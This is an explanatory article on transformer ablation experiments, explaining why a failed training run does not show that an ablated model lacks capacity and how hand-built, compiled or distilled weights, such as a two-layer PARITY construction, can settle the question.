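# Showing that an ablated transformer can represent a solution that training does not find

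## Why a failed training run does not show that an ablated transformer lacks capacity

A transformer is the type of neural network behind current large language models. It is a stack of layers, and its output depends on its weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. To find out which parts a task needs, researchers remove a part or freeze it at its random starting values, then train the rest and test the result. This kind of experiment is called an architectural ablation. The reduced network is an ablated transformer, and the same network with nothing removed or frozen is the full model.

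When an ablated transformer fails to learn a task, the failure alone does not show that the task needs the missing part. Some setting of the remaining weights may solve the task, and training may have missed it. To find out, someone has to obtain working weights for the ablated transformer by a method other than training from random values.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer takes in a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words or, in the small tasks common in this literature, single symbols. One such task is PARITY, which is to report whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector of $d$ numbers, the token embedding. A positional encoding is a second vector, which depends only on the place in the sequence. The network adds the two, so that position $i$ starts with

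$$z_i = e(x_i) + p(i).$$

Attention moves information between positions. Three weight matrices turn the vector at each position into a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, a manual of ways to write algorithms into transformer weights, define the rest as follows:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i^\top k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}}, \qquad \alpha_{i,*} = \text{softmax}(s_{i,*}), \qquad c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j.$$

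The softmax turns the scores in row $i$ into positive weights $\alpha_{ij}$ that sum to 1. These weights form the attention matrix, whose row $i$ gives the weight of each position's value in the result at position $i$. One set of query, key and value matrices makes up an attention head, and a layer usually runs several heads in parallel. Most language models also apply a causal mask, which sets $\alpha_{ij}$ to zero wherever $j$ comes after $i$.

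The MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward network) comes next and works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function such as setting negative entries to zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Attention and the MLP each add their output to the vector already at the position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes an attention head as reading from the residual streams of the positions up to the current one and writing to the current one.

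Layer normalisation keeps these vectors at a steady scale. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\text{LN}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{var}(x) + \epsilon}}.$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. It looks like a programming detail, yet some results about capacity turn on it.

An output layer at the top of the network converts the final vectors into a probability for each possible answer. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over examples. On a yes-or-no task, a network that always gives each answer probability ½ has a cross-entropy of 1 bit, and one that always gives the correct answer probability 1 has a cross-entropy of 0. Training lowers the cross-entropy on the training data by gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the weights.

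### Three kinds of ablation

Frozen attention replaces the attention matrix with a fixed one. *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?* (Dong, Noci and colleagues, 2025) introduces a version called MixiT, in which every layer mixes the positions according to a random matrix that stays the same throughout training and for every input. All the other weights train as usual.

Another ablation removes the positional encodings (NoPE). The transformer can still get some information about token order, because the causal mask gives each position a different set of predecessors.

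Frozen-QK, the third kind, keeps the query and key matrices at their random initial values. The attention matrix still varies with the input, and it changes during training because the vectors that the frozen matrices multiply come from parts of the network that do train. The ablation is therefore milder than its name suggests. In experiments by Dong and colleagues, the frozen-QK model came close to the full model on retrieval and language modelling.

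On a retrieval task, where the input lists up to 30 key-value pairs and the model must return the value for one queried key, the full model reached 100% accuracy and MixiT reached 11.24%. Dong and colleagues write that MixiT "is unable to solve these tasks", which is a stronger claim than their result supports. The experiments show that MixiT did not learn the task under their training procedure, with a grid search over its settings.

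### Capacity and trainability

Let $\theta$ stand for the weights that remain free after the ablation, $L(\theta)$ for the loss on a stated test, and $\tau$ for the threshold below which the task counts as solved. The ablated transformer has capacity if

$$\exists\, \theta : L(\theta) < \tau.$$

Trainability also involves a procedure: a way of drawing the initial weights, an optimiser, a training set and a budget $B$ of steps. Let $\theta_B(s)$ be the weights that this procedure returns from random seed $s$. Trainability is then the probability

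$$p = \Pr_s\big[\,L(\theta_B(s)) < \tau\,\big].$$

The distinction between capacity and trainability predates the transformer. In *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016) asked why "gated" recurrent networks, which have switches that control their memory, did better than plain ones. They tuned each architecture with hundreds to thousands of training runs per task. All the common architectures stored about five bits of task information per parameter. The plain network stored slightly more than the gated ones but was far harder to train, so the advantage of gating lay almost entirely in trainability. The study measured capacity as an amount of information rather than a yes-or-no property. Its figures come from the best of many training runs, so they may understate but cannot overstate what the weights could hold.

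Trainability has to be a probability because training often either succeeds fully or fails completely. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers reset an upper layer in each of two small language models to random values and continued training, 80 times for each mixture of training data. Scores on a multiple-choice test fell into clusters depending on the seed. According to *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), models of the same size either solve a task reliably or fail at it entirely, and larger models are more likely to succeed. If a procedure succeeds one time in ten, there is about a 35% chance that ten runs will all fail.

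Capacity depends just as much on the choice of loss and threshold. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) wrote weights by hand for a transformer that solves PARITY with perfect accuracy, but its cross-entropy climbs towards 1 bit as the strings get longer, which is barely better than guessing. Layer normalisation with $\epsilon = 0$ can make the cross-entropy arbitrarily low, but training still does not find a solution. Chiang and Cholak therefore treat recognising a language, reaching low cross-entropy on it and learning it as three separate questions.

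*Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) offers an account of how training can miss a solution that exists. The paper uses the terms expressivity and learnability for roughly what capacity and trainability mean here. Its account relies on sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the answer for a given string. In PARITY every flip changes the answer, so a string of length $N$ has sensitivity $N$. In MAJORITY, which asks whether more than half the bits are 1s, most strings have sensitivity zero. For transformers with $\epsilon = 0$, Kövér and colleagues prove that randomly drawn weights almost surely give a function with many low-sensitivity strings, once the strings are long enough. The weights that compute PARITY at every length therefore occupy a region of zero volume, just as a line has zero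 area. Such a region can still contain points, so a solution can exist even though a random draw has probability zero of landing on it.

The theorem describes random weights, before training. In experiments, the bias towards low sensitivity persisted through training, while transformers learned MAJORITY reliably. The case $\epsilon > 0$, which is used in practice, is more restrictive. Kövér and colleagues show that, in this case, no transformer of the kind they study can compute any non-constant yes-or-no function at all lengths with a fixed margin of confidence. This does not contradict the hand-built PARITY model, because its margin shrinks as the strings grow.

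There are other examples besides PARITY. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) cites about a dozen studies in which gradient descent struggled to learn compositions (functions that apply one operation to the result of another), although transformers can easily express them.

### What each outcome implies about the removed part

Combining the two properties gives four cases. The table assumes that the full model learns the task under the same procedure. If the full model also fails, we can't infer anything about the missing part from the ablated model's failure. For example, Chiang and Cholak failed to train transformers on PARITY even though no part had been removed.

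| | Training from scratch finds a solution | Training from scratch finds none |
|---|---|---|
| **Some setting of the free weights solves the task** | The task does not need the part, and neither does this training procedure. | The task does not need the part. The part helps this procedure find a solution. |
| **No setting of the free weights solves the task** | Impossible. If it seems to happen, the test is too easy or the ablation is incomplete. | A model of this size and shape needs the part to solve the task. |

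A failed training run shows that training did not find a solution, but it does not show whether the ablated transformer can represent one. If it can, a better initialisation or a different curriculum might let it learn the task without the removed part. If it cannot, no training procedure will help, and the designer has to restore the part or change the architecture in some other way.

### Why a working example settles the matter and a failed attempt does not

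An ablated transformer has the capacity for a solution if at least one setting of its weights implements it. One working set of weights therefore proves capacity, regardless of where the weights came from or how unlikely training would be to find them. Lack of capacity means that none of the infinitely many settings works, so a person who tries a handful of ideas for writing suitable weights and gives up has not shown it.

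PARITY shows how difficulty in training can be mistaken for a lack of capacity. In 2020 Michael Hahn proved that transformers with a simplified attention, in which each position takes its value from exactly one other, cannot compute PARITY with any fixed number of layers. This seemed to explain why ordinary transformers struggle with it, but the proof does not cover ordinary softmax attention. Two years later Chiang and Cholak produced their two-layer model, which uses softmax attention and computes PARITY.

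Failing to express a solution in a programming language is no better evidence that a transformer lacks capacity than a failed training run. In *ALTA*, Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024) present a language whose compiler turns programs into transformer weights, and they point out that the compiler can produce only a small part of the space of possible weights. For instance, it has limited support for numerical computation, and its output contains no layer normalisation. A transformer may therefore be able to represent an algorithm that cannot be written in ALTA.

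Showing that capacity is absent takes an impossibility proof. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026), in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers*, give one for the transformer with a single layer, and its steps show how much such a proof has to cover:

1. In a one-layer model only the attention at the last position affects the answer. Fix the last bit. Every other position then contributes a term that depends on its own bit alone, so each head outputs ratios of linear functions of the input bits.
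2. The rest of the network, from the MLP to the choice of the most probable answer, amounts to a logical formula over the real numbers whose size does not grow with the input. A classical theorem turns this formula into a fixed number of polynomial equalities and inequalities of bounded degree.
3. A known bound on such polynomials then limits the average sensitivity of the whole model, over strings of length $n$, to about $\sqrt{n}$ times a power of $\log n$.
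4. PARITY has average sensitivity $n$, so for long enough strings no choice of weights can compute it.

The argument does not depend on training or on particular weight values, so it covers all possible weights. However, it only concerns whether one fixed set of weights can work at every length. A one-layer model with a wide enough MLP could handle all strings up to some maximum length.

Neither the 11.24% result nor the linearity of MixiT's attention step settles whether MixiT has the capacity for retrieval. Dong and colleagues support their reading by remarking that the attention step is linear in its input, so it cannot approximate nonlinear functions such as the one that retrieval requires. That is true of the attention step alone, but MixiT also has trainable MLPs, which are nonlinear, so the remark does not rule out that the whole stack could perform retrieval.

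### When the training data are the cause

A run can also fail when the model has enough capacity and the optimiser fits the training examples. Many settings of the weights may fit those examples, but only some of them solve the task as intended.

A simple example is FIRST, the task of reporting whether a string begins with a 1. Chiang and Cholak built a transformer that solves it at any length. But when they trained transformers on strings of length 10 and tested them on strings of length 1,000, accuracy was hardly better than guessing. To explain this, they analysed a simplified one-layer model in which a single number $c$ sets how strongly attention favours the first position. The model is right on every string of length $n$ only if $c > \ln(n-1)$. This threshold is about 2.2 for $n = 10$ and about 6.9 for $n = 1{,}000$. With $c$ between these values, the model classifies every short string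 correctly but gets some long ones wrong, and nothing in the short strings favours a larger $c$.

Shaw and colleagues turn this into a general test. They call a program minimal with respect to a training set if removing any one component of certain kinds would change at least one prediction on that set. They prove that if a program is not minimal, the compiled transformer contains weights that can change freely without affecting any training prediction. This remains true even when training supervises the program's intermediate steps as well as its final answer, so longer training on the same data will not determine those weights. The training loss is a useful first check. If it is low while the test loss is high, the ablated transformer has at least found a way to fit the examples, and it makes sense to suspect the data before the architecture.

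### Three ways to obtain the weights

When a training run fails, three controls can still produce an ablated transformer that solves the task. The most direct uses hand-built weights, which a person sets to carry out an algorithm they have worked out for the ablated transformer. In the second, the person writes the algorithm as a program, in ALTA or a similar language, and a compiler produces the weights. The third starts with a full model that has already learned the task. The experimenter copies its weights into the ablated transformer, or trains the ablated transformer to imitate it, and repairs whatever the missing part has broken.

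## Stating exactly what the ablated model must be shown to hold

All three controls end with weights for one particular network, so the experimenter has to say beforehand which network that is and what counts as solving the task. "A transformer with frozen attention can do retrieval" is too vague to test. It may be true at one width and false at another, or true for 60 tokens and false for 6,000. A testable claim adds the frozen values $\phi$ and the range of inputs to the earlier condition for capacity:

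$$\exists\,\theta : \text{accuracy}(f_{\theta,\phi}) \ge \tau \quad \text{on inputs of a stated format and length},$$

where $f$ is a network with a stated depth, width, number of heads and numerical precision.

### What to fix before running the control

Whether an ablated model can represent a solution can depend on its depth alone. In the induction heads task, the model finds the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and returns the token that came after it. In a two-layer transformer, the first layer can give each position a copy of the token before it, and the second can match those copies against the current token. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer cannot solve the task unless it is exponentially larger than a two-layer one needs to be.

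The number of heads matters for a harder version, the $k$-hop task, which repeats the lookup $k$ times. In the string *adcada*, the last token is *a*. The previous *a* is followed by *d*, and the *d* before that one is followed by *c*, so the 2-hop answer is *c*. According to *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026), a one-layer transformer with $k$ heads and no MLP cannot solve the $(k+1)$-hop task. The proof translates any string of $k+1$ bits into a hop problem whose answer gives the parity of the bits, which such a network cannot compute.

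Numerical precision limits how much information a single number can carry. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024) considers three graph problems, one of which is to decide whether a graph is connected. A one-layer transformer of width $m$ with $H$ heads, working with numbers of about $\log N$ bits, can solve them on inputs of length $N$ only if

$$mH \ge c\,\frac{N}{\log N}$$

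for some constant $c$. With unlimited precision, a network could pack the whole input into the digits of one number, and a bound of this kind would no longer hold. A capacity claim should therefore name a number format, such as 32-bit floating point.

The values of the frozen parts also need to be recorded. In *Not all parameters are born equal*, Bogoychev (2020) trained Turkish–English translation models in which all the attention matrices, including the value matrices, stayed frozen. He scored them by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation. The full model scored 24.3, compared with 22.3 with random frozen attention matrices and 19.4 with diagonal ones, which pass their input through. Freezing also lowered the score more in smaller models. Random frozen attention lowered it by 2.0 points in the largest model, 3.4 in one less than a third of its size, and 6.7 when he cut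 the embedding width of the largest model from 1,024 to 128. These scores were measured after training, so they reflect both what the models can represent and how well they train. They still show that the result of a control run at another size, or with other frozen values, may not apply to the original experiment.

When some weights are frozen at random values, the claim that a model can represent a solution can mean that working free weights exist for the particular values in the experiment, for almost every random draw, or for at least one draw. To explain a failed run, the experimenter needs working free weights for the values used in that run. A theorem can cover almost every draw. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) gives such a theorem for transformers with all weights random and only the prompt free, although a constant in the theorem depends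 on the draw.

### Four versions of one transformer

The experiments by Dong and colleagues show how much these choices affect the reading of a result. Their full model follows Llama, a widely used language model design. Besides Frozen-QK and MixiT they trained a Frozen-MLP model, whose MLPs keep their initial random values while the attention trains. MixiT multiplies the values by the matrix

$$I + W - \bar W,$$

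where $I$ is the identity, $W$ is random and $\bar W$ contains the column averages of $W$. Each position therefore keeps its own value with a weight near 1 and adds small random amounts of the others.

MixiT differs from the full model in a second way. Llama encodes position by rotating queries and keys, and MixiT has neither, so Dong and colleagues gave it trained position vectors instead. The latest version of the paper, from September 2025, has these results:

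| | Full model | Frozen-MLP | Frozen-QK | MixiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval (accuracy) | 100% | 100% | 97.01% | 11.24% |
| $k$-hop induction heads (accuracy) | 99.99% | 99.89% | 96.73% | 48.58% |
| Wikitext-103 (log perplexity) | 2.78 | – | 3.07 | 3.73 |
| Fineweb-edu (log perplexity) | 3.05 | – | 3.16 | 4.08 |

Log perplexity is the cross-entropy of next-token prediction, measured here in natural logarithms, and lower is better. On Wikitext-103, a set of Wikipedia articles, the full model's average uncertainty is about that of a choice among 16 equally likely tokens. The equivalent number of tokens is about 22 for Frozen-QK and about 42 for MixiT.

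Whether Frozen-QK "solves" retrieval depends on the accuracy threshold. It gets about 120 of the 4,000 test sequences wrong, so it passes at 95% but fails at 99%. Language modelling has no natural pass mark, so the claim has to include one defined relative to the full model. If the limit is a gap of 0.2 in log perplexity, Frozen-QK passes on Fineweb-edu, a dataset of educational web text, but fails on Wikitext-103.

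MixiT's retrieval score of 11.24% is close to guessing and would fail any reasonable threshold for success. The number of key-value pairs varies evenly between 1 and 30, so a model that picked one of the listed values at random would be right about 13% of the time.

Anyone who writes weights for this task should also state that the keys are distinct, or say which occurrence of a repeated key counts. Dong and colleagues describe drawing each key independently from about 128 possible keys. The queried key would then appear more than once in about a tenth of the sequences, usually with different values, which would leave the correct answer ambiguous. The full model scored 100%, so the actual data probably contained no such conflicts.

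Here is one possible specification for testing whether MixiT can do retrieval. The sizes and task come from the experiment, while the precision and threshold are examples.

| To be fixed | Example |
|---|---|
| Depth | 2 layers |
| Width | 1,024, with 4,096 hidden units in each MLP |
| Heads | 4 |
| Precision | 32-bit floating point |
| Input format | Vocabulary of 256 tokens; distinct keys, each followed by its value, then one of the keys again as the query |
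| Input length | 1 to 30 pairs, or 3 to 61 tokens |
| Success threshold | 99% accuracy on new sequences |
| Frozen values | The same random mixing matrices as in the failed run |

### Why a theorem about unlimited heads does not settle a fixed model

Dong and colleagues also argue for the capacity of Frozen-QK mathematically. Their Theorem 5.1 concerns causal functions, whose output at each position depends only on the input up to that position. It states that one layer of attention and MLP, with random frozen query and key matrices, can approximate every continuous causal function on a bounded set of inputs as closely as desired. The proof has four steps:

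1. Every head has its own random query and key matrices, so each head computes a different attention pattern from the same input. Applying one pattern to the input vectors gives one random feature.
2. *Are Transformers universal approximators of sequence-to-sequence functions?* (2019) proves that transformers whose weights are all free can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded set.
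3. A general theorem about random features extends such results from chosen features to randomly drawn ones.
4. In the actual model the value matrices and the MLP are also trainable, so it can do at least as much as a weighted sum of the random features.

The theorem guarantees that some number of heads is enough for each function and each permitted error, but it does not bound that number. The retrieval model has four heads, so it could lack the capacity for retrieval even if the theorem is true.

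This also explains why the theorem is consistent with the proofs that one layer is not enough for induction heads. As Yang and colleagues state the result, a single-layer transformer cannot compute induction heads if its size grows more slowly than the length of the input.

Lower bounds of this kind can be just as uninformative about one fixed network. At $N = 61$, $N/\log_2 N$ in the graph bound is about 10, while a network of width 1,024 with four heads has $mH = 4{,}096$. Unless the constant $c$ is very large, the bound does not exclude this network.

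Theorem 5.1 also needs an assumption that its statement omits. The attention formula in the proof has no position vectors added to the input. If all the input vectors are equal, every attention pattern averages equal vectors, so the layer gives the same output at every position. It therefore cannot approximate a function that returns 1 at the first position and 2 at the second, although this function is continuous and causal. Adding position vectors to the input removes the counterexample, but rotating the queries and keys does not, because the values would still be equal.

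### How free embeddings make up for frozen queries and keys

Frozen-QK can look up a key because training still moves the vectors that its random matrices compare. Before scaling, the score between a query vector $x_q$ and another vector $x_j$ is

$$x_q^\top B\, x_j, \qquad B = W_Q^\top W_K,$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the frozen query and key matrices. Here is a made-up example in two dimensions:

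$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.3 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad x_q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The product $x_q^\top B$ is $(0.6, -0.8)$. If training places the matching key at $(3, -4)$, its score is $0.6 \times 3 + 0.8 \times 4 = 5$. Nine other keys at $(0,0)$ each score 0. The matching key then receives

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5 + 9} \approx 94\%$$

of the attention, leaving out the query's own key and the usual scaling. Another matrix $B$ would call for another key vector, but a suitable one exists as long as $x_q^\top B$ is not zero.

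The rank of $B$, which is the number of independent directions the matrix can produce, matters when there are many different queries. In retrieval, each of about 128 possible queries has to score high with its own key and low with all the others. If the rank is at least 128, the queries can have 128 mutually perpendicular directions. A matching key with a score of 7.6 then gets 94% of the attention against 127 keys that score 0.

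If the rank is 2, all the directions lie in one plane. They can still pick out the right key if they are spaced evenly around a circle, but neighbouring keys score almost as high as the correct one. To reach 94%, the correct score has to be about 2,860, which is only about 3.4 higher than each neighbour's score. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, consecutive values at that size are 16 apart, so rounding can erase the difference. The lookup is therefore still possible at low rank in exact arithmetic, but it needs long vectors and high precision.

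The retrieval set-up provides ample rank. With width 1,024 and four heads, each head has 256-dimensional queries and keys, and the product of its random query and key matrices almost surely has rank 256. The real model's task is harder than the example in one respect, because the same token vector has to serve several heads and supply the values as well. Training still found a solution. In attention maps from a trained Frozen-QK model, each token in the first layer attends to the token before it, and in the second layer the query attends to the correct value, as in the two-step method described above.

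### Random transformers with trained embeddings

In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) froze much more of the model. They kept all the attention and MLP weights of two-layer transformers at their initial random values and trained only the token embeddings, position vectors and output layer. One of their tasks, needle-in-a-haystack, requires retrieval from up to 30 pairs with distinct keys. The table gives median test accuracies over ten random restarts.

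| | Random, width 1,024 | Random, width 16 | Fully trained, width 1,024 | Fully trained, width 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needle-in-a-haystack | 100% | 7.5% | 100% | 12.0% |
| Addition modulo 199 | 100% | 1.3% | 100% | 97.2% |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 100% | 67.5% |
| Parenthesis balancing | 100% | 87.3% | 92.3% | 100% |

At width 1,024, the trained embeddings prove that the frozen model can represent a solution to each of the four tasks. At width 16, we can learn little about freezing from needle-in-a-haystack, because the fully trained model fails too. Modular addition is more informative, because the fully trained model nearly solves it at that width and the frozen model does not. Freezing has therefore taken away capacity, trainability or both.

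These results are also evidence about what Frozen-QK can represent, because a random transformer is a Frozen-QK model whose value matrices and MLPs have their initial values. If a random transformer solves a task, the Frozen-QK model with the same frozen queries and keys can also represent a solution. The Frozen-QK model of Dong and colleagues uses a different architecture and encodes positions differently, so the proof does not carry over exactly, but it still makes training the likely cause of the missing 3% in retrieval.

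"Embeddings" is too vague a term for a specification. Zhong and Andreas got 17.7% accuracy on needle-in-a-haystack when they trained only the output layer, and 100% when they trained only the input embeddings. On ten-digit addition, freezing only the position vectors cut accuracy from 100% to 48.5%. The addition result is also for numbers written with their digits in reverse order, which was done to make the task easier.

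The random transformers did badly at memorising a random value between 1 and 512 for each of 262,144 keys. At width 128, the full model memorised 80.54% of the values and the random transformer 4.53%. To store the whole table, the random transformer would need to hold about 9 bits in each of its 262,784 free parameters. A parameter usually has 32 bits, so counting bits does not rule out a solution. But the full model stored only 2.88 bits per parameter, and 9 would be far more than training achieves in practice.

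Adding a trainable layer does not reduce a transformer's capacity, because the layer can learn to add nothing to the residual stream. A frozen random layer cannot learn this, so adding one may reduce capacity. In experiments by Dong and colleagues on decimal addition, the random transformer scored 100% with 2 layers, 23.53% with 8 and 22.88% with 16. The drop could come from lost capacity as well as from harder training, so a control for the 16-layer model has to use 16 layers.

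### Does MixiT lack the capacity for retrieval?

The linearity of MixiT's attention step does not seem to explain its failure at retrieval, because it should also have kept MixiT from modular addition. MixiT reached 100% on addition modulo 599, even though the answer is not a linear function of the two numbers and they arrive at different positions. The attention step can carry both numbers to one position, where the MLP can compute the answer.

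A similar division of labour could work for retrieval when the input has a maximum length. Here is a naive construction for 30 pairs and a query:

1. In the first layer, set the value matrices to zero. The attention step then adds nothing, and each position keeps its own token and position vectors.
2. Let the first MLP switch on one feature for each combination of token and position. With 256 tokens and 61 positions, this takes 15,616 features, each with its own coordinate in the residual stream.
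3. In the second layer, the fixed attention matrix adds a random multiple of each earlier feature to the last position. Features from different positions have separate coordinates, so they cannot cancel out, and the random multiples are almost surely not zero. The vector at the last position now determines the whole input.
4. Use the remaining MLPs to find the key that matches the query and return its value. There are finitely many possible inputs, so sufficiently wide MLPs can do this.

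The construction shows that a very wide MixiT can do retrieval on inputs of bounded length. The trained model had a width of 1,024, and whether a model that size can do the same remains open. A more compact code would fit within that width, since eight on-off features can identify one of 256 tokens, and 61 positions would then take 488 features. The MLPs would still have to find the matching key from this code with 4,096 hidden units each, possibly using more than two layers. The score of 11.24% lacks a capacity control until someone writes down those weights and tests them, or proves that none exist.

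The mixing matrix also suggests why training might miss a solution. For width 1,024 and length 61, the paper's formula gives a position a weight of about 1 on itself and typically about 0.004 on each other position. At the start of training, the last position therefore receives a very weak signal from the pairs it has to search.

### An ablation that provably removes capacity

Some ablations do make a task impossible, and the proof can be short. Consider a transformer encoder, which has no causal mask, and remove its positional encodings. Reordering the input then reorders the output in the same way and changes nothing else. *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) defines this property, permutation equivariance, as

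$$f(\pi \cdot x) = \pi \cdot f(x)$$

for every reordering $\pi$. It holds because each step treats all positions alike. The embedding depends only on the token, attention adds up contributions from all positions regardless of their order, and the MLP applies the same function everywhere. A stack of such steps has the same property, whatever its weights.

A transformer encoder without positional encodings cannot solve retrieval tasks in which only token order indicates which value belongs to which key. For the pairs A–1 and B–2 followed by the query A, the right answer is 1. For the pairs A–2 and B–1 followed by the same query, it is 2. Both inputs contain the same tokens and end with the same query, so the encoder's output at the query is identical and must be wrong for one of them. More width, depth, heads or precision would not help. *Approximation Rate of the Transformer Architecture for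 Sequence Modeling* (2023) concludes more generally that a transformer without positional encodings "inherently cannot approximate" targets that depend on order. Trainable positional encodings remove the restriction. NoPE language models need separate treatment because a causal mask breaks the symmetry that the proof relies on.

No setting of this encoder's weights can beat guessing on the retrieval task if the values in each list are all different, because the tokens contain no information about which value belongs to the queried key. Its accuracy over lists of 1 to 30 pairs then averages at most about 13%. MixiT scored about the same, but it has position vectors, so this proof doesn't rule out weights that would score higher.

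## Writing the weights by hand

Once the specification is set, the experimenter can write the free weights by hand and run the resulting transformer. This requires an algorithm for the task and a way to express each of its steps as attention or an MLP. Chiang and Cholak's transformer for PARITY is a good example because it is small enough to follow number by number.

### From an algorithm to weights

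The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose an algorithm built from two kinds of operation: combining information from several positions, which attention can do, and calculating at a single position, which an MLP can do.
2. Give each variable of the algorithm its own direction in the residual stream. In the simplest case this is one coordinate of the vector.
3. Set the weights of each head and MLP so that it carries out one operation, reads the variables it needs and writes the result to a coordinate that is still zero.
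4. Run the network on the inputs named in the specification and compare its answers with the correct ones.

Step 3 uses empty coordinates because attention and MLPs add to the residual stream and do not overwrite it. Yang and colleagues compare the result to a straight-line program, in which each variable gets its value once and every later line can read it. Their manual has ready-made weights for the common operations, including these:

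| Operation | Weights | Exact? |
|---|---|---|
| Average a variable over all positions | Query and key matrices zero, value matrix copies the variable | Yes |
| Leave a layer's attention unused | Value matrix zero | Yes |
| Test whether two whole numbers are equal | Three hidden units in an MLP | Yes, for whole numbers |
| Fetch a variable from a chosen position | Query and key matrices that give this position the highest score | Approximate with softmax |
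| Multiply two variables | Three hidden units with GELU, a smooth nonlinear function | Approximate |

Fetching is approximate because softmax gives every position some weight, so the result includes a little of the other positions' values. Scaling up the scores reduces the error. Suppose the chosen position scores at least $\gamma$ higher than any other, each input has at most $N$ tokens, and the variable is always 0 or 1. Yang and colleagues show that multiplying the queries by $\ln(8N)/\gamma$ brings the result within ¼ of the correct value, and an MLP can then round it. For $N = 61$ and $\gamma = 1$, the factor is about 6.2.

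A construction usually needs far fewer coordinates, heads and layers than the ablated model has. The experimenter can set the spare trainable weights to zero, so that extra layers pass their input on unchanged. Frozen parts need more care, because their output may change the construction's variables.

### A two-layer transformer for PARITY

Chiang and Cholak started from a 1986 network by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, which is not a transformer and handles strings of one fixed length. It counts the 1s, checks whether the count $k$ is at least 1, at least 2, at least 3 and so on, and adds up the results with alternating signs. If $k$ is 3, the first three checks succeed and the sum is $1 - 1 + 1 = 1$. If $k$ is 4, the sum is 0.

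This algorithm does not carry over directly because attention weights sum to 1. When the counts of odd and even positions differ, the two groups get different weights and the alternating terms no longer cancel. Chiang and Cholak therefore changed the comparison so that their transformer finds the one position whose number equals $k$ and checks whether that position is odd or even.

The transformer is an encoder without a causal mask. A special token called CLS, for "classification", stands at position 0, and the network gives its answer there. Let $n$ be the number of tokens including CLS. The positions run from 0 to $n-1$, so there is a position for every possible count, including zero. Each vector has nine coordinates:

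| Coordinate | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Whether the token is 0, 1 or CLS | Token embedding |
| 4 | $i/n$ | Positional encoding |
| 5 | $+1$ at even positions, $-1$ at odd ones | Positional encoding |
| 6 | $k/n$ | First attention step |
| 7 | $1/n$ | First attention step |
| 8 | $1/n$ where $i = k$, otherwise 0 | First MLP |
| 9 | The output $s$ | Second attention step |

The calculation runs as follows:

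1. In the first layer, one head has zero query and key matrices, so every position receives the same weight $1/n$. Averaging coordinate 2 gives $k/n$, and averaging coordinate 3 gives $1/n$, because exactly one token is CLS.
2. The first MLP tests whether $i = k$. It uses three ReLU units, which replace negative values by zero, and combines them with the factors 1, −2 and 1:

$$\frac{\max(0,\,k-i-1) - 2\max(0,\,k-i) + \max(0,\,k-i+1)}{n}.$$

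   For whole numbers this is $1/n$ if $i = k$ and zero otherwise.

3. In the second layer, two heads read coordinate 8 from the CLS position. The odd head gives odd positions a score of $c$ and even positions a score of $-c$, where $c$ is any positive constant. The even head does the opposite. The output $s$ is the odd head's result minus the even head's.
4. The output layer turns $s$ into the probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$ that the count is odd. This is above ½ exactly when $s$ is positive.

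For even $n$, the output is

$$s = (-1)^{k+1}\,\frac{2\tanh c}{n^2}.$$

For odd $n$ the formula is longer, but the sign still depends only on whether $k$ is odd.

Take the string 101 with $c = 1$. Here $n = 4$ and $k = 2$.

| | CLS | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position $i$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| $k/n$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $\max(0, k-i-1)/n$ | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $\max(0, k-i)/n$ | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
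| $\max(0, k-i+1)/n$ | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Result of the test $i = k$ | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Weight in the odd head | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.440 |
| Weight in the even head | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.440 | 0.060 |

Only position 2 contributes to the output:

$$s = 0.25 \times 0.060 - 0.25 \times 0.440 \approx -0.095,$$

which agrees with $-2\tanh(1)/16$. The probability of an odd count is about 0.476, so the network correctly classifies the string as even. Changing the middle bit to 1 moves the match to position 3. The output becomes $+0.095$ and the probability 0.524.

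### Accuracy without confidence

Even on this short string, the network's cross-entropy is 0.93 bits, barely better than the 1 bit of a coin toss. At $n = 1{,}000$ and $c = 1$, the output is about $\pm 1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, so the correct answer gets a probability of 0.5000004 and the cross-entropy is about one millionth of a bit below 1. A larger $c$ hardly helps, because $\tanh c$ cannot exceed 1.

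Chiang and Cholak implemented the construction in PyTorch and tested it on strings with lengths drawn from 1 to 1,000, where it achieved perfect accuracy. They measured the cross-entropy on 1,000 random strings at each length and found that it quickly approached 1 bit as length increased.

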